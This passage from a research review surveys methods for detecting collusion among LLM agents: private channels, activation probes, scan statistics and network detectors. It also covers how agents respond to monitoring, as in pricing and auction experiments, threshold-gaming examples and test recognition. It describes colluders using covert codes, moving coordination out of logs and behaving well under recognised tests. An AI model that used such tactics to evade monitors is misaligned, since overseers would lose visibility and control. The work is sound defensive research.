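A second measure, coalition advantage, compares the average loss of coalition members with that of the other agents. An agent's loss is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If coalition members lost 1 point on average and the others lost 4, the coalition's advantage is 3. Nakamura and colleagues also have a language model read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

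### A private channel for nineteen models

In their main test, Nakamura and colleagues ran each of 19 models with and without a private channel for two randomly chosen agents. They changed nothing else, and all the agents had ordinary cooperative instructions.

Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence of collusion. If the channel had no effect, each model would still have roughly even odds of a rise, and 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time. The average change was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). By contrast, when the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, 15 models gained an advantage, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

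The judge's rating did rise reliably without any such instruction, by 0.51 points on average, but even this is hard to interpret. In one private message, an uninstructed agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner choose another to avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate than anyone else has, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read would help to separate the two effects.

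One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show a gain in its actions. Over 50 paired runs, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers picked this model because its first ten runs looked high, and the 50 appear to include those ten, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### Collusion on paper

Agents often plan to collude and then don't follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They describe a partly corrupted agent as one that maximises

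(1 − λ) × team score + λ × the coalition's own goal

An agent with λ = 0 is loyal to the team, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the coalition. The researchers set one value of λ through the instructions and infer another from behaviour; the agents don't calculate it themselves. In "collusion on paper", the instructions call for a high λ but the actions look as if λ were close to 0.

Agents running the model Kimi-K2 talked about colluding but gained little, and bad luck doesn't explain this. The researchers let the colluders choose tickets first, in case other agents had been claiming the good ones. This made no significant difference, and the colluders still didn't take the better tickets available to them.

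Some pairs also gain an advantage without saying anything the judge finds suspicious. Across the 19 models, the change in coalition advantage had no significant correlation with the change in the judge's rating. An operator who wants to catch both plans and results therefore needs a network of messages and a network of actions, or one network with two kinds of edge.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested an auditor that read the private channel and reported any coordination on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the auditor cut the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But its instructions were to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, even if the agreement affected no one else. The test included no honest pairs with a reason to talk privately, so it didn't measure how often the auditor would disrupt useful work.

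### Who can talk to whom

The layout of the communication network changes how much a coalition achieves. Nakamura and colleagues compared a complete layout, in which every agent can talk to every other, with a line, a star and three kinds of random network. In a meeting-scheduling task, dishonest agents repeatedly claimed that one colleague was away all week. In most layouts, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, but the team's score fell less than would be expected from the rise in belief.

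When each liar chose a different victim, the score fell further but fewer agents believed the claims. Belief often stayed low in the complete and star layouts, where any two agents are at most two steps apart and honest agents can easily check a claim with someone else.

The same tactic can help a coalition in one network layout and hurt it in another. In the ticket task, colluders running GPT-4o mini tried posing as the organisers. This cut the reward they missed from 8.2 to 3.1 points in a star network but raised it from 3.6 to 9.4 in a random network. Such failures happened when both colluders went for the same ticket. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the exact sizes mean little.

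A network detector can flag patterns that come from the layout rather than from collusion. In a star layout, every message passes through the centre whether or not any agents collude, so a search for groups will mostly find the layout the operator chose. Honest runs are therefore a fair comparison only if they have the same layout.

### Combining scores when the coalition is unknown

Rose and colleagues instead look for collusion in the agents' internal activations. Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 committee scenarios in which four agents vote between two options and two of them may have secret instructions to push the worse one. The researchers discarded runs in which the colluders didn't coordinate or didn't both vote for their target, which left 36 of 50. They then trained a probe to distinguish the activations of colluders from those of honest agents in the same discussions.

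The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor has to turn four scores into one verdict without knowing who the colluders are. For any possible group *G*, it can calculate how much likelier the scores are if *G* colludes than if nobody does:

Λ(*G*) = *p*(scores if *G* colludes) / *p*(scores if nobody colludes)

The monitor can then use the largest Λ over all groups or the average. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best for every coalition size and signal strength. The largest Λ works better when signs of collusion are rare but strong, and the average works better when they are weak but frequent.

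Two of their rules follow from the largest-Λ approach under simple assumptions. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, and Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.1, Peak Suspicion gives 2.0 and Deception Split gives 1.8 − 0 = 1.8.

If the scores of honest agents are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, four honest agents will have an average split of about 1.33, because the rule always puts the two highest scores on one side. A split of 1.8 is therefore less alarming than it looks, and the alarm threshold has to be set using splits measured in honest groups.

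A third rule, Activation Alignment, is the closest to a network method. It measures how similar the internal states of each pair of agents are, then averages over all six pairs. The similarities could serve as edge weights in a network, but the average doesn't show which pairs are similar.

### Transfer to new tasks

Rose and colleagues then applied the committee-trained monitors to seven tasks they had not been trained on. Six involved sabotage or slanted advice, such as approving flawed code or talking up a stock. In the seventh, two blackjack players used a secret code in their table talk. The table gives AUROC for the best of five rules and for Activation Alignment.

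| Model | Sabotage and slanting: best rule | Sabotage and slanting: alignment | Blackjack: best rule | Blackjack: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The GPT-OSS figures for sabotage and slanting cover only three of the six tasks because the model did not collude successfully enough in the other three to give usable runs.

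Comparing pairs of agents worked well for blackjack, where one agent encodes a signal and another decodes it, but poorly for most of the other tasks, where colluders often have different roles. A network built from similarities between agents may have the same weakness.

Picking the best rule after seeing the results overstates how well detection would work in practice, because an operator would have to choose a rule beforehand. On blackjack with GPT-OSS, Activation Alignment scored 0.99, but Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The detection rates reported at a 1% false-alarm rate are also uncertain. With Llama, the best rule caught 38% of collusion in the sabotage and slanting tasks, and Activation Alignment caught all of it in blackjack. But there were only 20 honest blackjack games, so even if none triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high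 as 14%.

Colluders were harder to detect in larger groups on the sabotage and slanting tasks. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, Deception Split's score fell from 0.88 to 0.58, and Peak Suspicion's fell from 0.84 to 0.51. Detection in blackjack stayed nearly perfect. The decline in larger groups matters more than the near-perfect scores for groups of four because real deployments may have hundreds of agents.

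The monitors also did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a setting borrowed from another study, two agents are supposed to verify each other's work, but a bug stops them from sending each other enough information to do so, and some approve the work anyway. The best rule scored 0.73, and three of the five were close to 0.5. The collusion label is loose. A round counted as collusive if at least one agent colluded, and Rose and colleagues say that some of these agents may simply have judged badly.

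### Where reading the transcript fails

Blackjack was the hardest test for monitors that read messages. One colluder tracked the cards and signalled whether the remaining deck favoured the players, and the other adjusted its bets. Each pair invented its own code. In one game, a question meant a bad deck, a plain statement a neutral one, and an enthusiastic remark a good one.

Rose and colleagues gave language-model judges different amounts of help:

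| Judge | Help given | Collusive games flagged, of 20 | Honest games flagged, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instruction to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the committee task | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instruction | 20 | 20 |
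| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committee task | 11 | 0 |

A strong reader can therefore solve the task if it is told what kind of scheme to expect. When given only the committee examples, which the probes were also trained on, it missed almost half the games.

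A network of who spoke to whom would do no better, because all four players chat at every hand whether or not two of them are colluding. Bets are more promising, because the partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, while the honest players' bets had almost none. But a game has only eight hands, so the correlation must reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance, and it did so in only eight of the 20 games. A monitor that followed the same pair over many games could find the link without access to either agent's internal state.

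### Three ways to overrate a detector

Mohsin and Rahman argue that results like these overstate how well monitors detect collusion. They had committees of three to eight agents discuss a choice for four rounds and then vote. A second task asked review boards whether to approve flawed code. The paper gives totals of 2,500 committee and 1,476 code-review episodes, although its main committee comparison alone adds up to 2,900:

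| What some of the agents receive | Episodes | What a false alarm would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Secret instruction to collude | 1,000 | Not applicable, since these are the guilty cases |
| Honest reason to coordinate, with the same private channel | 600 | The detector reacts to private teamwork |
| Same instruction to collude, plus a note that they have refused | 300 | The detector reacts to the instruction |
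| Preference for the target option that they may disclose | 150 | The detector reacts to open advocacy |
| Public message that the target option would save money | 150 | The detector reacts to outside pressure |
| Nothing unusual | 700 | The detector misjudges ordinary discussion |

The first pitfall to check for is a leaked outcome. If "successful collusion" means that every colluder voted for the target, a detector that sees the votes can read the answer from them. A rule that only looked for a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. The AUROC of language-model judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

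A detector may also recognise the instruction to collude instead of the decision to follow it. In earlier tests, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. Mohsin and Rahman retrained the NARCBench probe on their own data and tested whether it could separate colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused. Its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. They also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags internal states that differ from normal ones. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of agents that refused.

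Rose and colleagues did check that a probe trained to separate two random groups of honest agents failed, as it should. This check rules out some flaws in the data but not this one, because neither group had a secret instruction.

Training on refusers helps less than it seems to. When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers and honest coordinators among the innocent training examples, their best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction, the refusal note and the private messages from the text the model was processing. With the same text removed, it was 0.75 to 0.80 on the code-review task and with two other models, so the instruction explains most of the signal but not all of it. The probe also flagged 59% of the colluders' episodes in which the agents never acted on the instruction.

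An alarm about an agent that refused to collude may show that someone tried to recruit the agent, but the alarm is the wrong basis for a penalty.

The remaining pitfall is comparing the probe with monitors that read public messages. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so even an excellent monitor had nothing to find. Beating such a monitor shows mainly that the probe had more information. However, these silent attempts seldom worked. They made up only 19% of the 412 successful attempts, which implies that about one in seven silent attempts succeeded, compared with nearly four in five of the others.

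### Decisions and goals inside the model

Some of the signal does concern the agent's own decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents instructions that left them free to join the scheme or refuse, and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe couldn't rely on the instruction because both groups had the same one. In the main test, after the researchers removed the instruction, this probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe.

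They also trained the goal of colluding into a model's weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. Probes trained only on instructed agents identified the altered agents with an AUROC of up to 0.995. At the original threshold, however, the best probe also flagged 21% of groups whose members had been trained similarly on honest examples, while the decision probe raised no false alarms but detected only 14% of the altered groups. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected some other effect of the training.

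The two benchmark papers differ on whether uninstructed collusion is visible in text. In the setting where two agents check each other's work, Rose and colleagues found that agents stated the collusion in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. On released episodes from the original study of that setting, Mohsin and Rahman found that simple word counts scored 0.89 while their probe scored 0.50, because the agents colluded openly in the channel. Both results may be right for the text examined, since Rose and colleagues used new runs and looked only at the agents' justifications and reflections. An operator can't assume that examining a model's internals always detects collusion better than reading its text.

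For a new detector, the most useful comparison is the share of all 1,000 committee attempts that each monitor caught before the vote, with a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Monitor | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Published NARCBench method, retrained | 6% | 0.78 |
| Best reader of which option each agent supports in public | 5% | 0.68 |
| Word-count classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| Best language-model judge | 25% | 0.67 |
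| Best version of the decision probe | 45% | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on refusers and honest teams | 86% | 0.99 |

A network detector that uses only public records should be compared with the 5% to 25% range, because the 86% result comes mostly from recognising the instruction and requires access to every agent's internal state.

### Searching for one unusual group

Mohsin and Rahman identify the colluders with a scan statistic, a method that statisticians first developed to find unusual regions on a map. It looks for the single group that differs most from everyone else and leaves the rest undivided. For a group *C*, their version calculates

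*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|rest|)

where |*C*| is the number of agents in the group and |rest| is the number outside it. The denominator is larger for lopsided splits, because an average over one or two agents is noisy.

Suppose six agents have suspicion scores of 3.0, 2.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.4. For any group size, the best group consists of the highest scorers, so the scan has to check only five groups:

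| Group | Scan statistic |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2.19 |
| Top 2 | **3.29** |
| Top 3 | 2.61 |
| Top 4 | 2.08 |
| Top 5 | 1.53 |

The scan reports the top two if 3.29 exceeds a threshold set on honest groups, and otherwise reports nobody. On the committee task, it identified the coalition exactly without being given its size. As an alarm, it caught 76% of attempts, compared with 86% for taking the highest score. The exact identification also depended on the probe, so the scan mostly identified which agents had received the instruction.

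No published study seems to compare scan statistics with community detection on agent logs, but the two methods have different strengths. Community detection uses ties between agents and usually assigns every agent to a group, whether or not it is colluding. A scan gives a yes-or-no answer with a false-alarm rate that an operator can set. But this version of the scan ignores ties, so it can't distinguish two agents that were working together from two that outsiders corrupted separately.

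A scan could use ties instead of individual scores. For each group, an analyst could compare *w*, the number of messages exchanged inside it, with *e*, the number expected from honest agents doing the same work:

excess = (*w* − *e*) / √*e*

Suppose three agents exchange 18 messages when they would normally exchange 6. Their excess is 4.9. A department of 20 that exchanges 430 messages when it would normally exchange 400 has an excess of 1.5. Markov Stability, which ignores the usual workload, might well rate the department as more persistent. The formula assumes that messages arrive independently, but real conversations come in bursts, so the analyst should replace √*e* with the spread measured in honest runs.

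The search is difficult because there are so many possible groups and sorting agents by score no longer finds the best one. With 1,000 agents, there are about 166 million groups of three and 8 trillion groups of five. Markov Stability could narrow these down by proposing groups at every scale, and the scan would then test whether any had more contact than its work required. The threshold would have to be set by running both steps on honest logs, since the search picks out groups that look unusual. Nobody appears to have tried this combination, which would miss any coalition that Markov Stability didn't propose.

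### A fair test for a network detector

The committee experiment shows how easily a network method could appear to succeed without detecting collusion. Suppose the operator logs who uses a private channel, and a detector checks only whether anyone does. Assume that every coalition, honest team and set of refusers has at least two members and therefore a channel. The detector has a perfect AUROC of 1 against the 1,000 innocent episodes without a channel. It scores 0.76 against all 1,900 innocent episodes, which still looks good, but only 0.5 against the 900 honest teams and refusers, because they have channels too.

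A fair test therefore needs honest teams that talk as often, as privately and in the same pattern as the colluders. It also needs agents that refuse to collude but stay in contact with the agents that tried to recruit them, since a detector could otherwise succeed by detecting that the conversation stopped. Repeating the test with the private channel removed from the log, much as Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, would show how much the detector depends on that channel.

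Every attempt should count, including those that fail, and the log should end before the outcome. The cutoff matters especially for networks built from actions, because if an analyst links agents that voted alike, the network contains the votes and the detector becomes a complicated version of the rule that scored 0.990. Voting records from earlier, unrelated decisions would be fair to use.

The researchers should fix the false-alarm rate in advance and run enough honest episodes to check it. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* honest episodes, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below about 1% takes 300 episodes without a false alarm, and showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000. They should also report the rate for each kind of innocent group. A 1% rate over 1,900 episodes allows 19 false alarms, and if all 19 fell on the 300 groups of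 refusers, more than 6% of those groups would be falsely accused.

Thresholds also need checking on new tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced rates of 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A network detector would probably need a new threshold whenever the operator changed the size or layout of a team.

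A multiscale search should also have to beat two simple methods, a count of each pair's messages and a community search at one resolution. In the committee task, message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size alone separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but they separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54.

Existing benchmarks are too small for this test. Their committees have at most eight agents, who speak in a fixed order, so the network of public messages looks the same in every episode. Testing a multiscale method requires dozens of agents in nested honest groups, such as pairs within teams within departments, and coalitions of different sizes both within and across those groups.

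## What changes when agents know they are monitored

Fraudsters also know that banks monitor their accounts, and they often know the exact rule the banks use. AI agents differ from fraudsters in how fast they can respond to monitoring, how many of them can respond at once, and how little effort the response takes.

### Behaviour near a known threshold

US financial institutions must report cash transactions above $10,000. The Government Accountability Office counted roughly 167 million such reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 (*Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). The threshold is public, so a customer who wants to avoid a report can deposit $9,900 at a time. FinCEN's term for breaking up transactions to evade the reporting rules is structuring. The examination manual of the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, applies the term even when the cash never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank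 on any one day. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that crime is a business and that criminals look for weaknesses in a bank's compliance systems.

Keeping deposits below the reporting threshold is a poor way to hide them. According to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), banks' software easily detects this practice, called structuring, from the size, frequency and location of the deposits. Criminal cash mixed with the takings of a legitimate business is harder to find, especially if the business is exempt from the reports. A public threshold can therefore lead careless offenders to keep their deposits just below it, where a second check finds them, while more careful offenders use another method.

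The Rabobank study also searches below $10,000, and *Network Analysis of Global Banking Systems and Detection of Suspicious Transactions* warns that launderers can exploit fixed thresholds. But the Rabobank study doesn't establish that the Dutch bank's customers were avoiding that figure.

Mexico provides clearer evidence that behaviour responds to a rule. The government taxed cash deposits above a monthly threshold from 2008, changed the threshold in 2010 and repealed the tax in 2014. Bachas, Higgins and Jensen (2020) found that deposits in firms' accounts at a large Mexican bank bunched sharply at the threshold once the tax began. The bunching moved when the threshold changed and stopped after the repeal. Because this was a tax threshold and not a reporting one, the study shows how firms respond to a known threshold but is weak evidence about criminals.

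Cash deposits also rose by 34% right after the repeal. The tax had evidently kept cash out of the bank, but a fall in deposits alone can't show whether firms handled less cash or kept it elsewhere. Similarly, an operator that sees less coordination in its agents' log can't tell from the log alone whether the agents are coordinating less or doing so outside it.

### How agents differ from launderers

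An agent can adapt to monitoring faster than a firm can, because it can change its behaviour in the next message after a warning appears in its instructions, while a firm that wants to avoid a threshold has to change how it handles cash.

Copies can also share what they learn. Suppose each of 100 launderers has a 10% chance of working out a bank's secret rule. If they work alone, about ten will succeed. Now suppose 100 agents have the same individual chance but share a memory. If any one of them succeeds, they all learn the rule, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. On the wiki, a single agent noticed the order of the moderator's deletions and created a page that would survive longer. A detector may therefore fail suddenly against such agents, rather than gradually as it might against separate criminals.

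Agents may know about a published detector from their training data or a web search. Ghanem assumes that colluders know the detector's design and decision rule but can't see the honest logs the operator used to set its threshold. An operator could likewise treat the method as public and keep those logs private.

Changing behaviour may also be easier for an agent than for a launderer. An agent can reword a message with almost no effort, although communicating less could make the coalition less effective. Penalties are less certain to deter agents. A launderer fears prison, but a fine or a ban affects an agent's choices only if its training or instructions make it act as though the penalty matters.

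An operator can rerun its agents, so before deploying them it can compare copies that are warned about monitoring with copies that are not. If the copies all respond to the warning the same way, their behaviour may bunch together, as the Mexican deposits did.

### Choosing a rule when others will respond

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) modelled this problem in *Strategic Classification*. The watcher first commits to a rule. The people it will judge learn the rule, then change their observable behaviour if they gain more from a better verdict than they lose by changing. The watcher should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have responded, which may not be the rule that best fits past data.

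Suppose a monitor flags any two agents that exchange more than ten private messages an hour. A colluding pair gains 22 points by avoiding a flag and loses 5 for each message it gives up. It will therefore give up as many as four messages, so pairs that would have sent 11 to 14 send ten and escape. If the operator lowers the limit to six, these pairs would have to give up at least five messages and lose at least 25 points, so they don't cut back and the monitor flags them. The lower limit also flags honest pairs that send seven to ten messages because their work requires it.

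In Hardt and colleagues' model, people change the features a watcher observes without changing the trait the watcher is trying to detect. Monitoring AI agents can also reduce harm if the agents respond by coordinating less and therefore do less harm.

Suppose a coalition keeps a share *w* of its usual coordination, all of it visible to the monitor. It gains 100*w*, the monitor catches it with probability *w*², and the penalty is 200. Its expected payoff is

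100*w* − 200*w*²

which is highest at *w* = 0.25. Full coordination would lead to certain detection and a loss of 100, while keeping a quarter gives an expected gain of 12.5. If harm is proportional to coordination, it falls by 75%. The chance of detection falls to 0.25², or about 6%.

Few alarms can therefore mean that the monitor is deterring collusion. With 100 such coalitions, the monitor would catch all 100 if they ignored it but only about six if they responded to it. An operator that judged the monitor by its catches might switch it off while it was preventing three-quarters of the harm. The operator could also overrate a monitor that catches many coalitions. If the penalty were only 50, each coalition would do best to continue in full, and the monitor would catch every one without reducing the harm they had already done.

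Few alarms no longer imply little harm if agents can coordinate through a channel that isn't monitored. Suppose the coalition can move any part of its coordination outside the log, where each unit is just as harmful but costs 40 to arrange. It now does best to keep 10% of its coordination in the log and move the other 90%.

| Coalition's response | Visible coordination | Chance of detection | Harm compared with no monitoring |
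|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the monitor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cuts back, with no other channel | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Moves most coordination out of sight | 10% | 1% | 100% |

The last case has the fewest alarms and no reduction in harm. The operator can't tell it from successful deterrence by counting alarms, so it needs a separate measure of harm, such as the prices customers pay or the quality of the team's decisions. It could tell a random half of its teams about the monitor, log every team, and compare alarms and harm between the two halves. If the informed teams had fewer alarms but caused no less harm, their agents probably moved their coordination elsewhere or changed how it looked.

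### Telling pricing agents about the monitor

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's prices but couldn't exchange messages. Some agents, but not all, were told that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both, to make sure they weren't colluding.

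The table shows the firms' average profit gain over 20 runs per condition. A gain of 0 means they earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

| Instructions | No warning | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate on price | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
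| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that warnings generally reduced collusion, but only marginally. Even the fall from 0.44 to 0.28 could be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. The rise from 0.32 to 0.62 is harder to attribute to chance, even allowing for the nine comparisons in the table. But it disappeared when the warning mentioned behaviour as well as thoughts, so it isn't clear that monitoring an agent's thoughts provokes collusion.

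A monitor that relied on the agents' written reasoning would have missed the increase. Another copy of the model read this reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion at 35.8% without the warning and 35.9% with it.

Profit gain is also an incomplete measure of harm. When Riemer and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. The agents priced so badly that both firms and customers were worse off. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, followed the same instruction and charged the competitive price of $1.47. Stronger models may also respond better to a monitoring warning, but the warning test used only the small model.

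*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reports a larger effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper's collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Among agents whose instructions stressed profitability, a warning that someone was monitoring the market cut the index from 0.57 to 0.24. Prices still ended above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with the warning, compared with all seven runs without it.

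### Warnings and penalties

In the same study, a penalty worked better than the warning, cutting the index to 0.08. The penalty was the overcharge the agents had built up multiplied by an estimated chance of detection, and it was deducted from their profits. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. A search of their written plans found no clear sign that they recognised a regulator, so a penalty can change behaviour even when agents don't know they are monitored.

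Riemer and colleagues also tried fines, which another copy of their model set after seeing the firms' prices and profits. The fines had no consistent effect. When the firms were told simply to maximise profit, fines lowered the profit gain from 0.44 to 0.39 with two firms but raised it from 0.15 to 0.31 with three. The model setting the fines was told to keep them small, and they came to about 3–5% of profits. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 study, the successful penalty also took only about 5% in the final rounds, when prices had fallen close to the competitive level. That penalty rose automatically with overcharging, which may explain why it worked when the fines did not work consistently, although the two studies used different models.

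Economic theory supports a penalty that grows with the harm. In a model of human cartels that the DeepSeek-V3.1 study builds on, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages proportional to the overcharge do. The fixed penalty in the earlier coalition example works only because the chance of detection rises with coordination. If the monitor caught the coalition 30% of the time however much it coordinated, the expected penalty would be 60, and the coalition would coordinate fully and still expect to gain 40.

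Other instructions can outweigh the threat of a penalty. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded metal over 30 rounds, with a competitive price of $90. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could message one another. In some sessions, the sellers were warned that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and another model read their messages. If that model found strong evidence of collusion, all sellers had to keep their messages to five characters from then on. In other sessions, the sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any that didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

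| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 |
| Messages allowed, with oversight | $86.24 |
| Messages allowed, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages allowed, with both | $96.16 |

Oversight lowered the price by $4.28 when there was no pressure, but by only $0.10 when there was. Under pressure, the sellers faced two threats and acted on the one about profit margins. An operator therefore can't predict a warning's effect without considering the rest of the agents' instructions.

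The warning may have done little. Removing the message channel, with no warning or overseer, lowered the price by $2.81, about two-thirds as much as oversight did. Agrawal and colleagues' overseer also restricted the channel, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about oversight from that of restricted communication. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate in the few characters they had left. One seller wrote in its private plan for a message that it wanted to learn what the others thought "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

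### Lower scores after a warning

Warnings can also change how well a detector works. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues (2026) told colluding agents that an activation probe was monitoring them. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught fewer of them, though its AUROC barely changed.

Mohsin and Rahman found a similar drop in their own committees, which reuse scenarios from NARCBench. They told every agent that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state, and kept the probe and its threshold unchanged. Recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to try to evade the monitor. False alarms fell almost to zero, because honest agents' scores had dropped too.

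Recall can fall this far while AUROC stays the same if every agent's score drops by the same amount. Suppose honest agents' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and colluders' scores have the same spread but mean 3.45. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest agents and 87% of colluders. If every score then falls by 1, the same threshold flags only 0.04% of honest agents and 55% of colluders. AUROC is 0.99 in both cases because colluders outscore honest agents just as often as before.

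In Mohsin and Rahman's test, resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. An operator that announces its monitor should therefore set the threshold using honest runs in which the agents received the same announcement. The colluders in this test tried to evade the probe only because their instructions told them to, and agents trained to evade it could be harder to catch.

No published experiment seems to have tested agents that were told a network detector was monitoring them, but some effects are predictable. If every agent halves its messages to every other agent, all the edge weights halve but the random walker's jump probabilities stay the same, so Markov Stability finds the same groups at the same Markov times. Halving does weaken a scan that counts messages. The three colluders in the earlier scan example, who exchanged 18 messages instead of the usual six, had an excess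 of 4.9. If everyone halves their messages and the operator keeps the old baseline, the excess falls to 1.2. With a new baseline of three, the excess is still only 3.5, because there are fewer messages to judge by.

Markov Stability loses its advantage if agents respond unevenly to monitoring. If colluders reduce their contact more than honest teams do, the jump probabilities change, and the groups the method finds may change too. Resetting a threshold can't recover ties that no longer appear in the log.

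### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may also suspect monitoring without being told about it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. The models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has since become more common for models to tell test settings from real deployment.

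Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed their alignment was being tested. The study covers individual models, but a coalition could respond in the same way.

This would make collusion look rarer than it is. Suppose agents collude in 5% of real tasks, recognise 80% of staged tests, and always behave well in the tests they recognise. The staged tests would show collusion in only 1% of cases. An operator that used this figure to estimate the precision of its alarms would greatly overestimate the ratio of false alarms to correct ones.

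Staged tests could also distort the comparison between honest and colluding teams. If honest agents write more carefully or contact fewer colleagues during a test, a threshold set on those runs may flag too many honest teams in ordinary work. Logs from real work would avoid this problem, but some teams in them may be colluding without the operator's knowledge. Riemer and colleagues want developers to certify pricing agents through behavioural tests, and they recommend keeping the tests off the public internet and replacing them often. This would stop models from learning particular tests in advance, but a model might still recognise a new test by its style.

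### Finding communities when some nodes tamper

Research on network algorithms has shown that groups can make themselves harder to find with standard community-detection methods. Theorists have responded by studying what a detector can still recover when some nodes choose their ties to mislead it.

*Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) studies a random network of two equal groups in which an adversary picks a small fraction of the nodes and rewrites all of their edges however it likes. In a network of *n* nodes, two nodes are linked with probability *a*/*n* if they are in the same group and *b*/*n* if they are not. The paper proves that an efficient algorithm can still assign nodes to groups better than guessing whenever (*a* − *b*)² > 2(*a* + *b*), the same condition that applies without tampering. Earlier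 robust methods could fail close to this threshold.

The result is possible because the adversary can't change the edges between two honest nodes. If 1% of the nodes are corrupt, about 98% of all pairs contain only honest nodes, and their edges still carry information about the two groups.

However, the guarantee covers the groups in the original network. In an agent log, those groups would be the honest teams, and the corrupt nodes would be the colluders. The theorem therefore implies that a coalition can't easily stop an operator from mapping the rest of the organisation. It doesn't guarantee that the operator can find the coalition, whose members can have any ties. The theorem also applies to large networks with two large groups, not to a handful of colluders inside a department.

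A reliable map of the honest teams would still help, because it could supply the normal workloads that a scan needs for comparison. This would work only if the colluders couldn't alter the log, so the platform should record interactions itself rather than rely on agents to report them.

### A limit on what any monitor can see

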